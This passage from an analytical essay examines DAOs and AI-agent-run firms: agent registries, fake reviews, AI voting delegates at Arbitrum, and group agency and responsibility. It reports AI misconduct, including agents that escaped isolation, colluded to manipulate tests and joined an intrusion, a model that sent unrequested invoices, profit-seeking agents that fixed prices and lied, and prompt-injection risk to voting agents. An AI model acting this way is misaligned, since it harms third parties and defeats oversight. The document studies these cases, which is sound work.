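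The researchers also looked for agents that take part in governance. Of the 855 projects they could classify, 44 mentioned governance and an agent in the same sentence of their descriptions. In 23 of these, the sentence meant only that token holders can vote. Another 11 described rules for restraining agents. In the remaining ten, agents take part in governance. These include ai16z's agent-led venture fund and a voting delegate from Autonolas. The ten were worth $1.39 billion, nearly all of it from Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain. The other nine were together worth $50 million, or 0.3% of the value of all the classified projects.

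Even ten may be too many, because the classification relies on projects' descriptions of themselves. A fund can describe itself as "agent-led" even if no agent chose any of its investments.

### What the ERC-8004 registries record

An agent hiring another agent needs some way to judge it. In August 2025, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard for keeping public records about agents in three registries on a blockchain. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

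| Registry | What it holds | What an entry proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A transferable token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses | The token's owner chose this file | Whether the agent exists or works |
| Reputation | Scores and labels from clients | A particular address gave this score | Whether that address ever used the agent |
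| Validation | Verdicts from independent checkers | A particular checker gave this verdict | Whether the checking method is sound |

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, a validator could put up a deposit and rerun the agent's task, check a cryptographic proof that a certain model produced the output, or rely on tamper-resistant hardware. Of the standard's three registries, the one for validation would provide the strongest evidence, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry running on the main networks. A later draft of the standard states that it can't guarantee that "advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

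*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a useful identity for an agent would link its operator, model version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An ERC-8004 entry need not include most of these.

### How many agents are active

Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 agents registered on three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| Network | Registered agents | No file at all | Valid file that lists a service |
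|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

The last column totals about 12,000 agents. This is only a rough guide to how many are active, because a listed service may not work and an agent with a faulty file may still work.

Some owners registered agents in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents. Bulk registration can be innocent. For example, the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses.

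The agents' tasks mostly take place off the blockchain, so the researchers analyzed the agents' advertised functions. About 99,000 agents had a usable description, but 77% of these used one of the 50 most common texts. Two thirds advertised trading or other financial services, mainly because 85% of the described agents on BNB Smart Chain used one of two templates. On Ethereum, only 16% of the descriptions included a concrete function.

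Later totals are larger and differ from each other. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks on 3 August. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 networks by 1 September. Jin's figure for Base is lower than the one Xiong's team found in May, so the public interface Jin's team used probably omits some identities. Neither total measures activity well. On BNB Smart Chain, about 265,000 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, a pattern that Shen and colleagues consider consistent with people opening many wallets in the hope of free tokens.

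Wallet records are more informative. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to agents that offer tools or data to other programs, and found that 445 had sent at least one successful transaction between January and August. Of their 87,359 transactions, 23% were transfers, 15% were trades on exchanges, 9% gave a program permission to spend tokens, and less than 0.5% were lending. The researchers could not classify just over half of the transactions. Some of the activity may be human, because the researchers used the owner's wallet when an agent had none of its own. Transactions also do not show whether a language model, a fixed program or a person made the decision.

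Agents can pay for services through x402, a protocol that lets a website quote a price to a program and collect stablecoins before responding. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million such payments on Base in 30 days, totaling $639,049. The average payment was 5.5 cents, and the average buyer spent about $38.

Shen and colleagues reported that payments fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August, but they tracked only one settlement contract. The wider count indicates that people were still using the protocol through other routes. Shen's team also showed that totals can be misleading. Of the $130,171 that passed through their contract, $103,687 arrived on one day in December 2025, when someone repeatedly split a payment of $9,997 in half. At least 42% of that day's volume was the same money counted more than once. Jin's total could include similar repeat counting.

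### Reviews for a fraction of a cent

An early draft of ERC-8004 required an agent to authorize each reviewer in advance. In the live version, anyone except the agent's owner or operator can leave a review, and the owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that about 99% of reviews on Ethereum and Base, and all of them on BNB Smart Chain, included no evidence of a payment or a task.

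The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n reviews, a single fake one can move its average to any target:

Fake score = (n + 1) × target − n × current average

Suppose an agent has 99 reviews that average 40 and its owner wants an average of 90. One review with a score of 5,040 is enough. If the registry capped scores at 100, the owner would need 495 fake reviews, costing about $1.34 in total at Base's median cost of $0.0027 each. Most agents have so few reviews that one or a few top scores would be enough.

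Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original source of funds. They flagged 91% of reviewers on Base, and removing those reviewers' scores left 87% of the rated agents there with no reviews. The true share of fake reviewers may be lower, because strangers can also share a source of funds, for example by withdrawing money from the same exchange. The standard's designers expected other services to filter out unreliable reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues write that no such filter exists yet.

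### Event Horizon's voters at Arbitrum

In September 2024, Arbitrum's DAO lent the votes of 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year to a pool run by Event Horizon, a group that builds voting tools. The loan was meant to give a voice to people who knew the project well but owned few tokens. According to L2BEAT, a research group that is also an Arbitrum delegate, the pool became the DAO's 19th-largest delegate, almost entirely because of the loan.

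Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants. Event Horizon then turned to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal in the pool. The DAO had not approved this change.

In May 2025 L2BEAT asked the DAO to choose between leaving the loan unchanged, cutting it to 100,000 ARB and ending it. Most delegates who gave their reasons in the forum thread, *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, favoured the cut. Several liked the idea of AI voters, and their main complaint was that Event Horizon had changed the purpose of the loan without asking. The delegation SEEDGov pointed out that the pool had 187 active agents although only 18 individuals had voted in December, and wondered who controlled the agents. Brook, of TiD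 Research, objected that the agents were untested and that outsiders could not see how they made decisions. Another delegate thought that replacing people with AI contradicted the reason for having a DAO.

Event Horizon supported the review. The pool's participants also voted for the cut, with 189 votes for 100,000 ARB, 25 for no change and three for ending the loan. The loan expired around September 2025, and Shreves reports that the DAO declined to renew it.

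Arbitrum's token holders could override the agents by recalling the votes at any time. The agents' influence is harder to judge. One delegate in the thread called 7 million ARB "massive voting power", but Brook looked at turnout in past constitutional votes and did not think that amount had been decisive. Shreves says that Event Horizon's agents handled more than $204 million in votes, but that sum may count the same tokens again for each vote in which they were used.

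Shreves concludes that an unauthorized change of purpose destroys legitimacy even when the results are good. The delegates' comments support the claim about legitimacy, but nobody showed that the results were good. Event Horizon had increased the number of votes in its pool without attracting more people, and the number of votes doesn't measure how well the agents chose.

Other experiments have been smaller or have closed. In *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*, blockful invited ENS token holders to assign votes to an experimental AI delegate. The company x23.ai, which summarized proposals and tracked delegates for 29 DAOs, shut down in September 2025 to look for a more profitable business. GovGPT, an assistant built for the Optimism network with a one-time grant, is still online.

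### Which hopes and worries have been tested

Supporters hope that agents will read every proposal and vote at almost no cost, which would help DAOs with low turnout. The blockchain entrepreneur Trent McConaghy argued that if busy holders handed their votes to an AI delegate, "we'd always get quorum" (quoted by ForkLog). Event Horizon's agents voted more reliably than people. But if the pool cast its 7 million votes whether or not agents took part, the loan raised the DAO's turnout and the agents added nothing. An agent helps a DAO reach quorum only when it votes with tokens that would otherwise go unvoted.

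Agents may be more useful for checking code, which few voters read. Shen and colleagues cite GPTScan, an early AI auditing tool that found nine vulnerabilities human auditors had missed and cost about one cent per scan. That price could make it affordable to check every proposal, although someone would still have to act on the warnings.

Balietti and colleagues worry that agents will miss changes in the outside world, that others will manipulate them, and that the people they represent will stop paying attention. They add that AI decisions are opaque and that no one is accountable for them. The Arbitrum case supports the accountability concern, because experienced delegates could not tell who was behind the agents or how they voted. It did not test whether agents miss outside changes, and it is poor evidence on inattention because most of the intended human voters had not taken part before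 the agents arrived.

Manipulation is a realistic danger for a voting agent because it has to read text written by people who want its vote, and attackers can hide instructions in that text. The surveys describe no successful attack of this kind on a DAO's AI delegate, but Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, accepted a single employee's false report of votes. The software around agents is also often insecure. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problems that developers had reported in agent and blockchain projects, and 118 concerned missing security controls. One tool let an agent run any command on its host computer. Only about 55% of the reports led to a substantive response.

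*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns of a more distant danger, autonomous agents that nobody can stop. It also judges that efforts to combine AI and blockchains are still at a very early stage. Shen and colleagues found that only two of 560 code repositories mentioned the standards that can give an agent limited, revocable authority over an account. They infer that most agents use an ordinary secret key or their operator's own wallet. An operator who also holds the key can stop such an agent by moving the money out, but until then nothing in the wallet limits what a mistaken or manipulated agent can spend.

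## Whether these organizations were group agents

Philosophers have written a great deal about companies as agents, but very little about DAOs or agent-run firms. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) lists "Do DAOs have moral agency?" as an open question. One of the few direct treatments is a master's thesis in law, *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations as Legal Persons* (Lybeck, 2022). Lybeck includes a section on group agency but focuses on whether a DAO can be a legal person, and concludes that it can.

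Nobody seems to have published a test of a particular DAO or agent-run firm against List and Pettit's conditions. The judgments in this table are therefore based on how a few well-documented organizations behaved, and some are open to dispute.

| Test | DAO with many active voters | DAO with one dominant delegate | Protocol with fixed rules | Agent-run firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps and corrects a picture of its situation | Yes, slowly | If the delegate does | Receives prices but can't question them | Yes, with frequent errors |
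| Has lasting aims | Often | The delegate's | Only built-in targets | Mostly the owner's |
| Acts, and tries again after failing | Yes | Yes | Acts, but never changes method | Yes |
| Notices and repairs conflicting decisions | Sometimes | If the delegate does | No | Sometimes, often with human help |
| Decides differently from its most powerful member | Yes | Rarely | Has no members | Only if rules, staff or other agents constrain the model |
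| Is easier to predict as an agent than from its parts | Untested | Probably not | No | Untested |

### The best case: MakerDAO after March 2020

The strongest argument for DAO agency is that the programs and the voters form one system. On this view, the system represents the world through oracle prices and approved settings, and its goals are the targets in its code. Its contracts act on these representations and goals without a further human decision.

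MakerDAO fits this description well. When its collateral auctions failed in March 2020, the protocol sold new MKR to cover the shortfall, and voters changed the auction settings. Someone who assumed only that MakerDAO wanted Dai to stay fully backed could have predicted roughly what happened without knowing who voted.

The voters are essential to this argument. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes three criteria that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use to place agents on a spectrum. An interactive system and its environment affect each other. An autonomous one can also change its state without a direct outside prompt, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which it changes. A smart contract is interactive, but it runs only when someone calls it and can't rewrite its own rules. MakerDAO's contracts and voters together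 met all three criteria.

Self-interest is a simpler explanation of the same events. MKR holders had to cover any shortfall, so protecting Dai also protected their own money. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie summarizes, argues that a company's actions always originate in its members and that the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. List replies that talk of group agents is justified when the behaviour can't be explained without it. The events of 2020 can't settle this, because the DAO's supposed goal and its members' interests called for the same decisions. A better test would be a series of votes in which the two conflicted.

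### Many voters and one view

A group's separate votes need not be consistent with each other, but sometimes they are. In 2023 Arbitrum's voters refused to approve the Arbitrum Foundation's budget and also rejected a proposal to make the foundation return 700 million ARB. A single person could consistently hold both positions, because the foundation had promised not to use those tokens until voters approved a budget.

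Arbitrum's DAO also noticed when one of its decisions had gone wrong. It had lent votes to Event Horizon for people to use, but AI agents largely replaced those people. L2BEAT, a delegate, asked for a review, and most delegates who gave reasons wanted to cut the loan. This resembles the self-correction that List and Pettit value in a group, but it depended on L2BEAT paying attention, and no program compares a DAO's new decisions with its old ones.

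A DAO might also be an agent to some degree. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, voting on how much to pollute. They then changed citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. The table compares the errors in these predictions with those of a baseline that assumed no change.

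| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens state their preferences and pay for the effect they have on others | 95.0% smaller |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 88.6% smaller |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 9.3% larger |

The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions, and most DAO votes are on yes-or-no proposals, not amounts. But it suggests that turnout matters for agency as well as for security. If a different handful of voters decides each proposal, the DAO is close to a random dictatorship, and treating it as one agent will do little to predict its decisions. At Compound, as few as three voters cast a majority of the votes on an average proposal. Treating Compound as one agent would be much more useful if they were usually the same three.

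### A dominant delegate

A permanent dictator would do very well in the same simulation, because the country would behave exactly like one citizen and treating it as an agent would give accurate predictions. Accurate predictions can therefore show that there is an agent without showing that the group is that agent.

It is difficult to call a DAO such as ENS a group agent, because one delegate held half of its delegated votes in 2025. If that delegate wins every vote, the DAO's aims are the delegate's, and they may change when the delegate sells or loses interest. At Curve, the dominant voter was a specialist firm, Convex, so any group agent behind Curve's decisions could be Convex rather than Curve itself.

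A large delegate is not always a dictator, though. A delegate who drops a proposal because the smaller holders would turn out to vote against it is taking the group into account. This would not appear in the voting record, because the proposal would never reach a vote.

A group can also hand power to a few people for a time without being under their control. MetaDAO, which makes decisions through a market, could not pass enough proposals to act efficiently. According to Ballandies, Carpentras and Pournaras (2025), in *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?*, MetaDAO temporarily appointed two "benevolent dictators" to act on its behalf. Companies appoint chief executives for similar reasons. The appointment would not rule out MetaDAO being a group agent if its members still set its aims and could end the arrangement.

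### Fixed rules

A protocol that nobody can change, such as Tornado Cash's permanent contracts, has the weakest claim to group agency of the four types. It meets List's three basic conditions about as well as a thermostat does, though a defender could say that it "wants" to carry out valid withdrawals and "believes" what its ledger records.

Jørgensen and colleagues offer a more precise test of agency, which is whether a system would adopt a different policy if its present one stopped serving its goal. A program that responds to every change in price can still fail this test, because its way of responding stays the same. They prove that if all the parts of a system have fixed policies, the system can't be an agent in any interesting sense. The proof assumes that the higher-level description of the system includes all the information its decision depends on.

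Terra's mechanism for exchanging UST and LUNA illustrates the difference. In May 2022 the software kept issuing LUNA long after this had begun to destroy LUNA's value. An agent trying to keep UST at a dollar would have tried another method. Terraform did so by spending reserves, and the validators eventually halted the blockchain.

The proof counts against calling the code by itself an agent. It doesn't count against calling the protocol and the people who can amend it an agent together, because those people do change their policies.

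### Forks and identity

Some definitions of a DAO do not treat it as an agent. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* defines it as a system that lets people coordinate and govern themselves. Ballandies and colleagues use "autonomous" to mean that the members are free from coercion. Other researchers have measured autonomy by how little a DAO relies on third parties, but an organization could be independent in that way without having aims of its own. These definitions suggest that the agent, if there is one, is the community that uses the system.

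However, a community can split, as Ethereum's did with the fork of July 2016. The resulting networks, Ethereum and Ethereum Classic, had the same history up to the fork, but their records differed on who owned the money taken from The DAO. They can't both be identical to the old network, because then they would be identical to each other. If an organization's identity lies in its rules and records, Ethereum Classic has the better claim, because it kept every entry the rules had produced. If identity lies in the members, Ethereum does, because most users and businesses moved to it.

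The fork also duplicated The DAO, leaving each branch with a copy that had the same code and, at first, the same token holders. Investors could reclaim their money on one branch, but the attacker kept it on the other, so whether The DAO lost $50 million depends on which copy is meant.

This makes it hard to hold a later organization to an earlier one's promises. It is weaker evidence that there was no agent before the split, since companies and countries also divide and few people conclude that they could never act. A DAO can also decide in advance which group will continue as the original. The rules of Nouns let members leave with a share of the treasury, so it was clear which group had left and which was still Nouns.

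The community is not an obvious agent either. Ballandies and colleagues describe a model in which each member looks only at what their own contacts use. A member on version A switches to version B if:

Share of contacts on A < 1 − q − c

Here q is A's relative advantage, which is 0.5 if the versions are equally good, and c is the cost of switching. If the versions are equally good and the switching cost is 0.1, members leave A only when fewer than 40% of their contacts use it. Two clusters of people who deal mainly with their own side can therefore stay on different versions indefinitely, splitting the network without a collective decision. Something similar happened at Ethereum, where each operator had to choose which software to run.

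### Agent-run firms

Degrees of agency also help in comparing DAOs with agent-run firms. Fourie cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who describe AI systems by their autonomy, power to affect the world, complexity of goals and range of tasks. Aave and the Stockholm café are nearly opposite on these dimensions. Aave controls billions of dollars but does only a few things. The café's agent, Mona, hired staff, dealt with regulators and planned menus, but had little money and often lost track of its orders.

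When one model makes all of a firm's decisions, there are no separate judgements to combine, so the impossibility results about voting give no reason to think the firm has attitudes beyond the model's. List accepts that he has no similar result for AI systems. He gives other reasons to treat an AI system as an agent distinct from its designers and owner, but they are not reasons to treat the firm as distinct from the model.

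Anthropic's office vending business had a better claim to being a group agent by the end of 2025. It had kept trading through two changes of model. French would count its rule about looking up prices before quoting them as part of how the firm decides. Its aim of making a profit also stayed the same through both changes, but that aim came from the owners and would probably have lasted only as long as they wanted it to.

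The people in the firm can matter as much as its rules. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* treats groups with both human and AI members as an additional kind of agent. The café may be such an agent, because its baristas reject plans they can't carry out. Unlike the members of a typical group agent, however, they have little say in the café's aims.

Several AI agents with different roles could in principle have a goal as a group that none of them has individually. Jørgensen and colleagues demonstrate this with a common design for learning systems, in which a "critic" tries to predict rewards accurately and an "actor" chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. Neither aims at the reward, but the researchers prove that in a simple one-step version the pair is equivalent to a single agent that does. A shop could work the same way if one agent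 forecast each product's profit and was judged only on accuracy, while another stocked whatever had the highest forecast. The shop would then pursue profit, although neither agent had been told to.

Project Vend's agents divided the work less cleanly. Adding an AI chief executive changed the firm's decisions but did not obviously add an independent point of view, because the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius.

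Experiments show that a group of models can behave differently from a single model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of three discussed moral dilemmas and favored utilitarian answers more than single models did. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the strength and form of a group's bias depend on how many agents it has. These differences don't show that a group has lasting goals, since crowds also behave differently from individuals. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the question of group agency by measuring whether agents act as an integrated unit. It reports that prompting agents to consider what the others might do made their goals more aligned, but that more work is needed to establish when such coordination develops.

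*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) predicts that AI-run companies will become coherent agents. It proposes an "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AIs would run. An AI manager would control the company's assets through a digital certificate and could pass limited powers to other AIs. The manager would have a strong reason to share power only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste or steal resources it needed. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money, leaving the coherent ones.

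These pressures are weak in the firms that exist today. Andon has kept its shop and café open despite their losses, and the owners largely decide what the agents may do. The prediction also partly supports the sceptic, because Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers, who may then be the only agents one needs to mention. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations may have beliefs and goals distinct from those of their parts, but it names no firm that does.

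### Moral responsibility

To be responsible as well, an organization would have to meet List's further conditions of moral judgement, access to the facts, and control.

Moral judgement is the hardest for a DAO to demonstrate. Aave's members told a borrower liquidated in the October 2025 crash that nothing could be done, but Chaos Labs, a contractor, promised compensation for the pricing error of March 2026. Together these answers express a reasonable principle, that Aave should pay for errors but not for bad luck. But they came from individuals and a contractor, so it is unclear whether the DAO itself held the principle. List thinks it does not matter how an organization produces its moral reasons, as long as outsiders can challenge it and get an answer from the organization itself. A DAO could come closer to meeting this condition by authorizing someone to answer for it.

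DAOs do better on access to facts, because their code and transactions are public. Even so, Tornado Cash's voters approved a proposal with a hidden function. DAOs vary in how much control they have. Compound's voters needed seven days to stop faulty payments in 2021, and a DAO whose founders can cancel any vote controls its decisions only with the founders' permission. A protocol with fixed rules fails all three conditions.

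The results for AI agents vary by model. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date of birth, Gemini 4 Neon gave one twice, and Qwen 3.8 billed strangers after considering whether that was too aggressive. An agent can still have control even if its owner can switch it off, just as employees are still responsible for what they do even if managers can overrule them. List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we should ask whether we need to treat a system as an agent choosing between alternatives in order to explain its behaviour. An agent comparing wholesalers might well pass that test. But it also needs reliable facts, and the agents in these firms often misremembered their own orders and purchases.

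People may still be responsible even if none of these organizations is. List assigns responsibility to those who carry out a decision, authorize it or design the system behind it, but he thinks their combined responsibility may not account for all of the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that such "responsibility gaps" exist. They argue that either the harm was an accident for which blame is not fitting, or someone is indirectly to blame, as a drunk person can be for causing harm because they could have stayed sober.

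The invoices Qwen sent are a good example of indirect blame. Nobody at Bottleneck Labs told it to send them, but the staff gave it an open-ended order to make money and stopped it only after people complained. The staff's responsibility seems to cover the harm, so there is little need to blame Qwen as well.

Blame for Compound's faulty payments is harder to assign, because the people who wrote, checked and approved the code may each have made only a small mistake. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would locate the problem in the lack of a way to stop the payments. They use the term "control gap" for cases where an agent has less control than it morally ought to have. Their suggested remedies include human control and safety engineering. Aave's guardians provide human control, and the price check at Project Vend is a simple form of safety engineering.

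Anonymity creates a different problem. A victim may not know whom to blame, because outsiders can rarely tell who is behind a delegate's address. Someone is still responsible, and calling the DAO the wrongdoer could help that person stay hidden.

Some writers have the same worry about AI. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to people and argues that giving AI systems a similar legal shield would make abuses worse. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, conclude that companies are the wrong model for the moral responsibility of AI agents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks emphasize that a fully autonomous machine, unlike a company, has no human members who take part in its decisions. A DAO does have such members, so blame can fall on those who voted for a harmful proposal,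 whereas in an agent-run firm it falls mainly on the owner and the model's developer, for what they set up and failed to supervise.

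## Arguments for and against learning from these cases about AI institutions

Using DAOs and small agent-run firms to predict how larger AI-run institutions will behave is an argument from analogy. It has four steps:

1. DAOs and today's agent-run firms have certain features.
2. Those features helped to cause particular failures, or to contain them.
3. Future AI-run institutions will have the same features.
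4. They will therefore probably fail in similar ways, and similar remedies will probably help.

The failure of a decentralized autonomous organization or automated firm is evidence about AI-run institutions only if they share features that contributed to the failure. A difference between them weakens the comparison only if it changes the effects of those features.

### The likenesses

Four likenesses bear on how the failures happened.

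- Both kinds of organization can act faster than people can review. Beanstalk paid its attacker in the same transaction as the vote, and Bottleneck's staff cancelled Qwen's invoices only after strangers had complained.
- Authority lies in written rules and permissions. Whoever holds an upgrade key can replace a protocol's code, and whoever controls an agent's instructions and bank login controls its firm.
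- Outsiders hunt for weaknesses. An attacker filed junk proposals at Synthetify to see whether anyone was watching, and reporters talked an office vending agent into giving away its stock.
- Owners stop paying attention. Build Finance's members voted down a takeover one day and missed its return the next.

The evidence for the last similarity comes almost entirely from DAOs. The owners of today's agent-run firms are experimenters who watch them closely because they want to publish the results. Owners who buy agents to save labour have a reason to watch less closely, but it is still only a prediction that they will.

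### The differences

A smart contract applies a bad rule exactly as written, as Terra's software did when it kept issuing LUNA, whereas an AI agent can notice that a rule no longer serves its purpose. AI institutions may therefore handle unforeseen situations better than DAOs have. They may also be worse at keeping to rules that people rely on, because an agent can reinterpret those too. Qwen, for example, decided that billing strangers was a legitimate sales action. Allen and colleagues doubt that agents will ever follow all of people's unwritten rules. They give the example of AI lawyers, which lack a human lawyer's life experience and need explicit training to match cultural norms.

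DAO voters are people with money at stake. MakerDAO's token holders had to pay for its failed auctions, which gave them a strong reason to fix the auction system. An agent loses nothing when its firm fails, so firms run by agents may not correct their mistakes in this way. An agent also has no personal use for a stolen treasury, but agents told to maximize profit have lied and colluded without any personal gain. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents put up tokens or reputation when they accept work and forfeit them if they fail. The tokens would usually belong to the agent's owner, so the threat works only if the owner monitors the agent or the agent's instructions make it avoid such losses.

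People can copy agents, and Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents that look separate may share a model and its systematic errors, so their agreement may be poor evidence. Suppose a harmful upgrade needs five signatures from a council of nine, and each member has a 10% chance of wrongly signing. The upgrade passes about once in 1,100 attempts if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if all nine are copies that always err together. Human councils are somewhere in between, since members often rely on the same briefing.

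Copying also weakens reputation, because an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. DAOs already have this problem with anonymous addresses, so their experience is directly useful for AI institutions.

Most agent-run firms are tiny and have a sponsor. Andon has kept its shop open through losses that might have closed an ordinary one, and a larger firm may have nobody willing to do that. Small firms also attract pranksters more than professional thieves. Someone who emptied the San Francisco shop's account in September 2026 would have got about $60,000, compared with the $182 million lost at Beanstalk. DAOs are therefore the better guide to attacks, while agent-run firms show more about everyday competence because DAOs rarely buy stock or hire staff.

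### Törnberg's principles and experiments

Törnberg thinks lessons from human institutions are a starting point for AI ones, and that researchers should test those lessons. He begins with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and organized efforts to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the test system.

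Törnberg concludes that aligning each model separately will not be enough, because the rules for how agents interact also affect what they do as a group. The incident is good evidence that groups of agents can do things a single agent probably could not. It is weaker evidence that better institutional rules would help, since these agents were already breaking the rule meant to keep them apart.

He derives seven principles from research on how communities manage shared resources and how groups reach reliable conclusions, and applies them to a scientific journal run by agents. He doesn't discuss DAOs. The last column adds a related case from a DAO or an agent-run firm.

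| Principle | Rule for the journal | Related case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Most token holders leave voting to a few |
| Accountable authority | Editors need a good record, and authors can appeal | Arbitrum elects its council, which reports on its actions |
| Separate functions | Soundness and importance get separate assessments | Project Vend's clothing agent did well in a job of its own |
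| Independent views | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, model families | Claudius and its AI chief executive shared a model and its weaknesses |
| Criticism and correction | Papers stay open to challenge, and replication earns rewards | Arbitrum's voters reconsidered their loan of votes to Event Horizon |
| Human direction | People set research goals and agents choose methods | Andon set the goal of profit and Luna chose the stock |
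| Adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | MakerDAO changed its auctions after they failed |

Törnberg expects some of these rules to backfire. For example, reviewers who need credits may write superficial reviews or collude, and editors promoted for past performance may become entrenched.

His proposed experiments would give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. One population might have to review papers before submitting its own, while another reviewed voluntarily. Researchers could plant errors in the papers and count how many each population caught. They would score a population's achievements separately from its obedience to human goals, because a rule might improve one and damage the other.

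Such experiments would avoid a major weakness of the evidence from DAOs. Aave and Compound differed in many ways besides their emergency powers, so nobody can be sure how much those powers mattered. Törnberg also proposes having testers attack the agents, though testers may not search as hard as thieves with millions to gain.

He reports no results yet. MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that he designed and runs, puts the first five principles into practice.

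### Proposals to govern AI through DAOs

Other writers want to use DAOs to control AI. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a global register of agents. Governments, developers, auditors, ethicists and users would vote on matters such as whether to approve a high-risk agent, and experts could have more votes in their own field. Oracles would report on each agent's behaviour, and smart contracts would automatically impose penalties, such as freezing its deployment.

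The proposal is conceptual, and two of its five authors list a DAO as their affiliation. Chaffer and colleagues propose automatic penalties to reduce delay and human intervention, but false reports would also trigger them. A pricing error at Aave led to the wrongful liquidation of 34 accounts, and a similar error under this proposal could freeze a clinic's diagnostic system. Extra votes for experts would make it harder to buy control, but whoever decided who counted as an expert would gain much of the power.

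*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) proposes using DAOs to coordinate people with robots, sensors and other machines. AI would make small decisions that people could override. This resembles "optimistic governance", in which a proposal passes unless enough people object. This saves voters' time, but Ballandies and colleagues acknowledge that contentious proposals may receive too little scrutiny. At Build Finance, nobody objected because nobody had looked at the proposal.

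Some proposals give votes to agents. *The Agent Economy* suggests allocating votes by tokens, reputation or contributed computing power. Anyone able to buy tokens or computing power could then buy control, as someone did at Term for $951. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents propose, debate and vote on rules that become smart contracts. Its central thesis is that if each agent is aligned with its owner, the agents together will be aligned with society. The simulated vending machines are a counterexample, because agents faithfully pursuing profit for their owners agreed to fix prices at the expense of customers who owned no agent.

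*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats low participation and concentrated power in DAOs as reasons why AI agents might help to run them. Other writers hope instead that DAOs will restrain agents. Both could be partly right, for instance if agents check the code and people keep the votes. The case for DAO-like tools is strongest where agents have many different owners, because such a group has no natural central point of control, as Allen and colleagues note. A business with a single owner, such as a café, does not need a DAO to restrain its agent.

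### The objection that DAOs vary too much

Gandorfer and Micheler, legal scholars who draw on the economic theory of the firm, doubt that anyone can generalize about DAOs. The theory starts from Ronald Coase's observation that finding trading partners and negotiating contracts costs money, and that firms exist because a manager's instructions are sometimes cheaper. Some scholars expected smart contracts to shift business from firms towards markets. Gandorfer and Micheler reply that some DAOs have hierarchies much like a firm's and others don't, and that using smart contracts doesn't determine which kind a DAO is. They add that a description of a DAO may be out of date within months.

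The variety among DAOs is a good reason to reject sweeping claims that they work or fail, but it is a weaker objection to claims about a single mechanism. For example, a thief benefits from instant payment whether or not the DAO is hierarchical. Variety can even help researchers compare mechanisms, as when the same attack hit Balancer pools with and without a working pause.

The theory also suggests a limit to the analogy. Firms adapt easily to surprises because managers can issue new orders, while whoever writes an unchangeable smart contract must anticipate events. An agent-run café is an ordinary hierarchy with an AI agent as its manager, so evidence about DAO voting has little bearing on it unless the café acquires many owners.

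### The expectation that better models will solve the problem

If Petersson of Andon is right that AI could run a company like Walmart in about two years, many of today's failures will soon be irrelevant. Forgotten orders and bad arithmetic should become rarer as models improve, and newer models are part of why the office vending machines became profitable. Better models might also prevent some failures at DAOs. An agent that read every proposal could have warned Build Finance's members about the second vote.

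However, greater ability does not determine who can stop an institution or who bears the losses from its mistakes, and attackers can use better models too. Honesty has not improved steadily either, since Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. In OpenAI's tests, the agents' skill at finding channels and sharing work made the intrusion possible. Better models will probably make fewer memory errors, but there is less reason to expect them to remove conflicts of interest.

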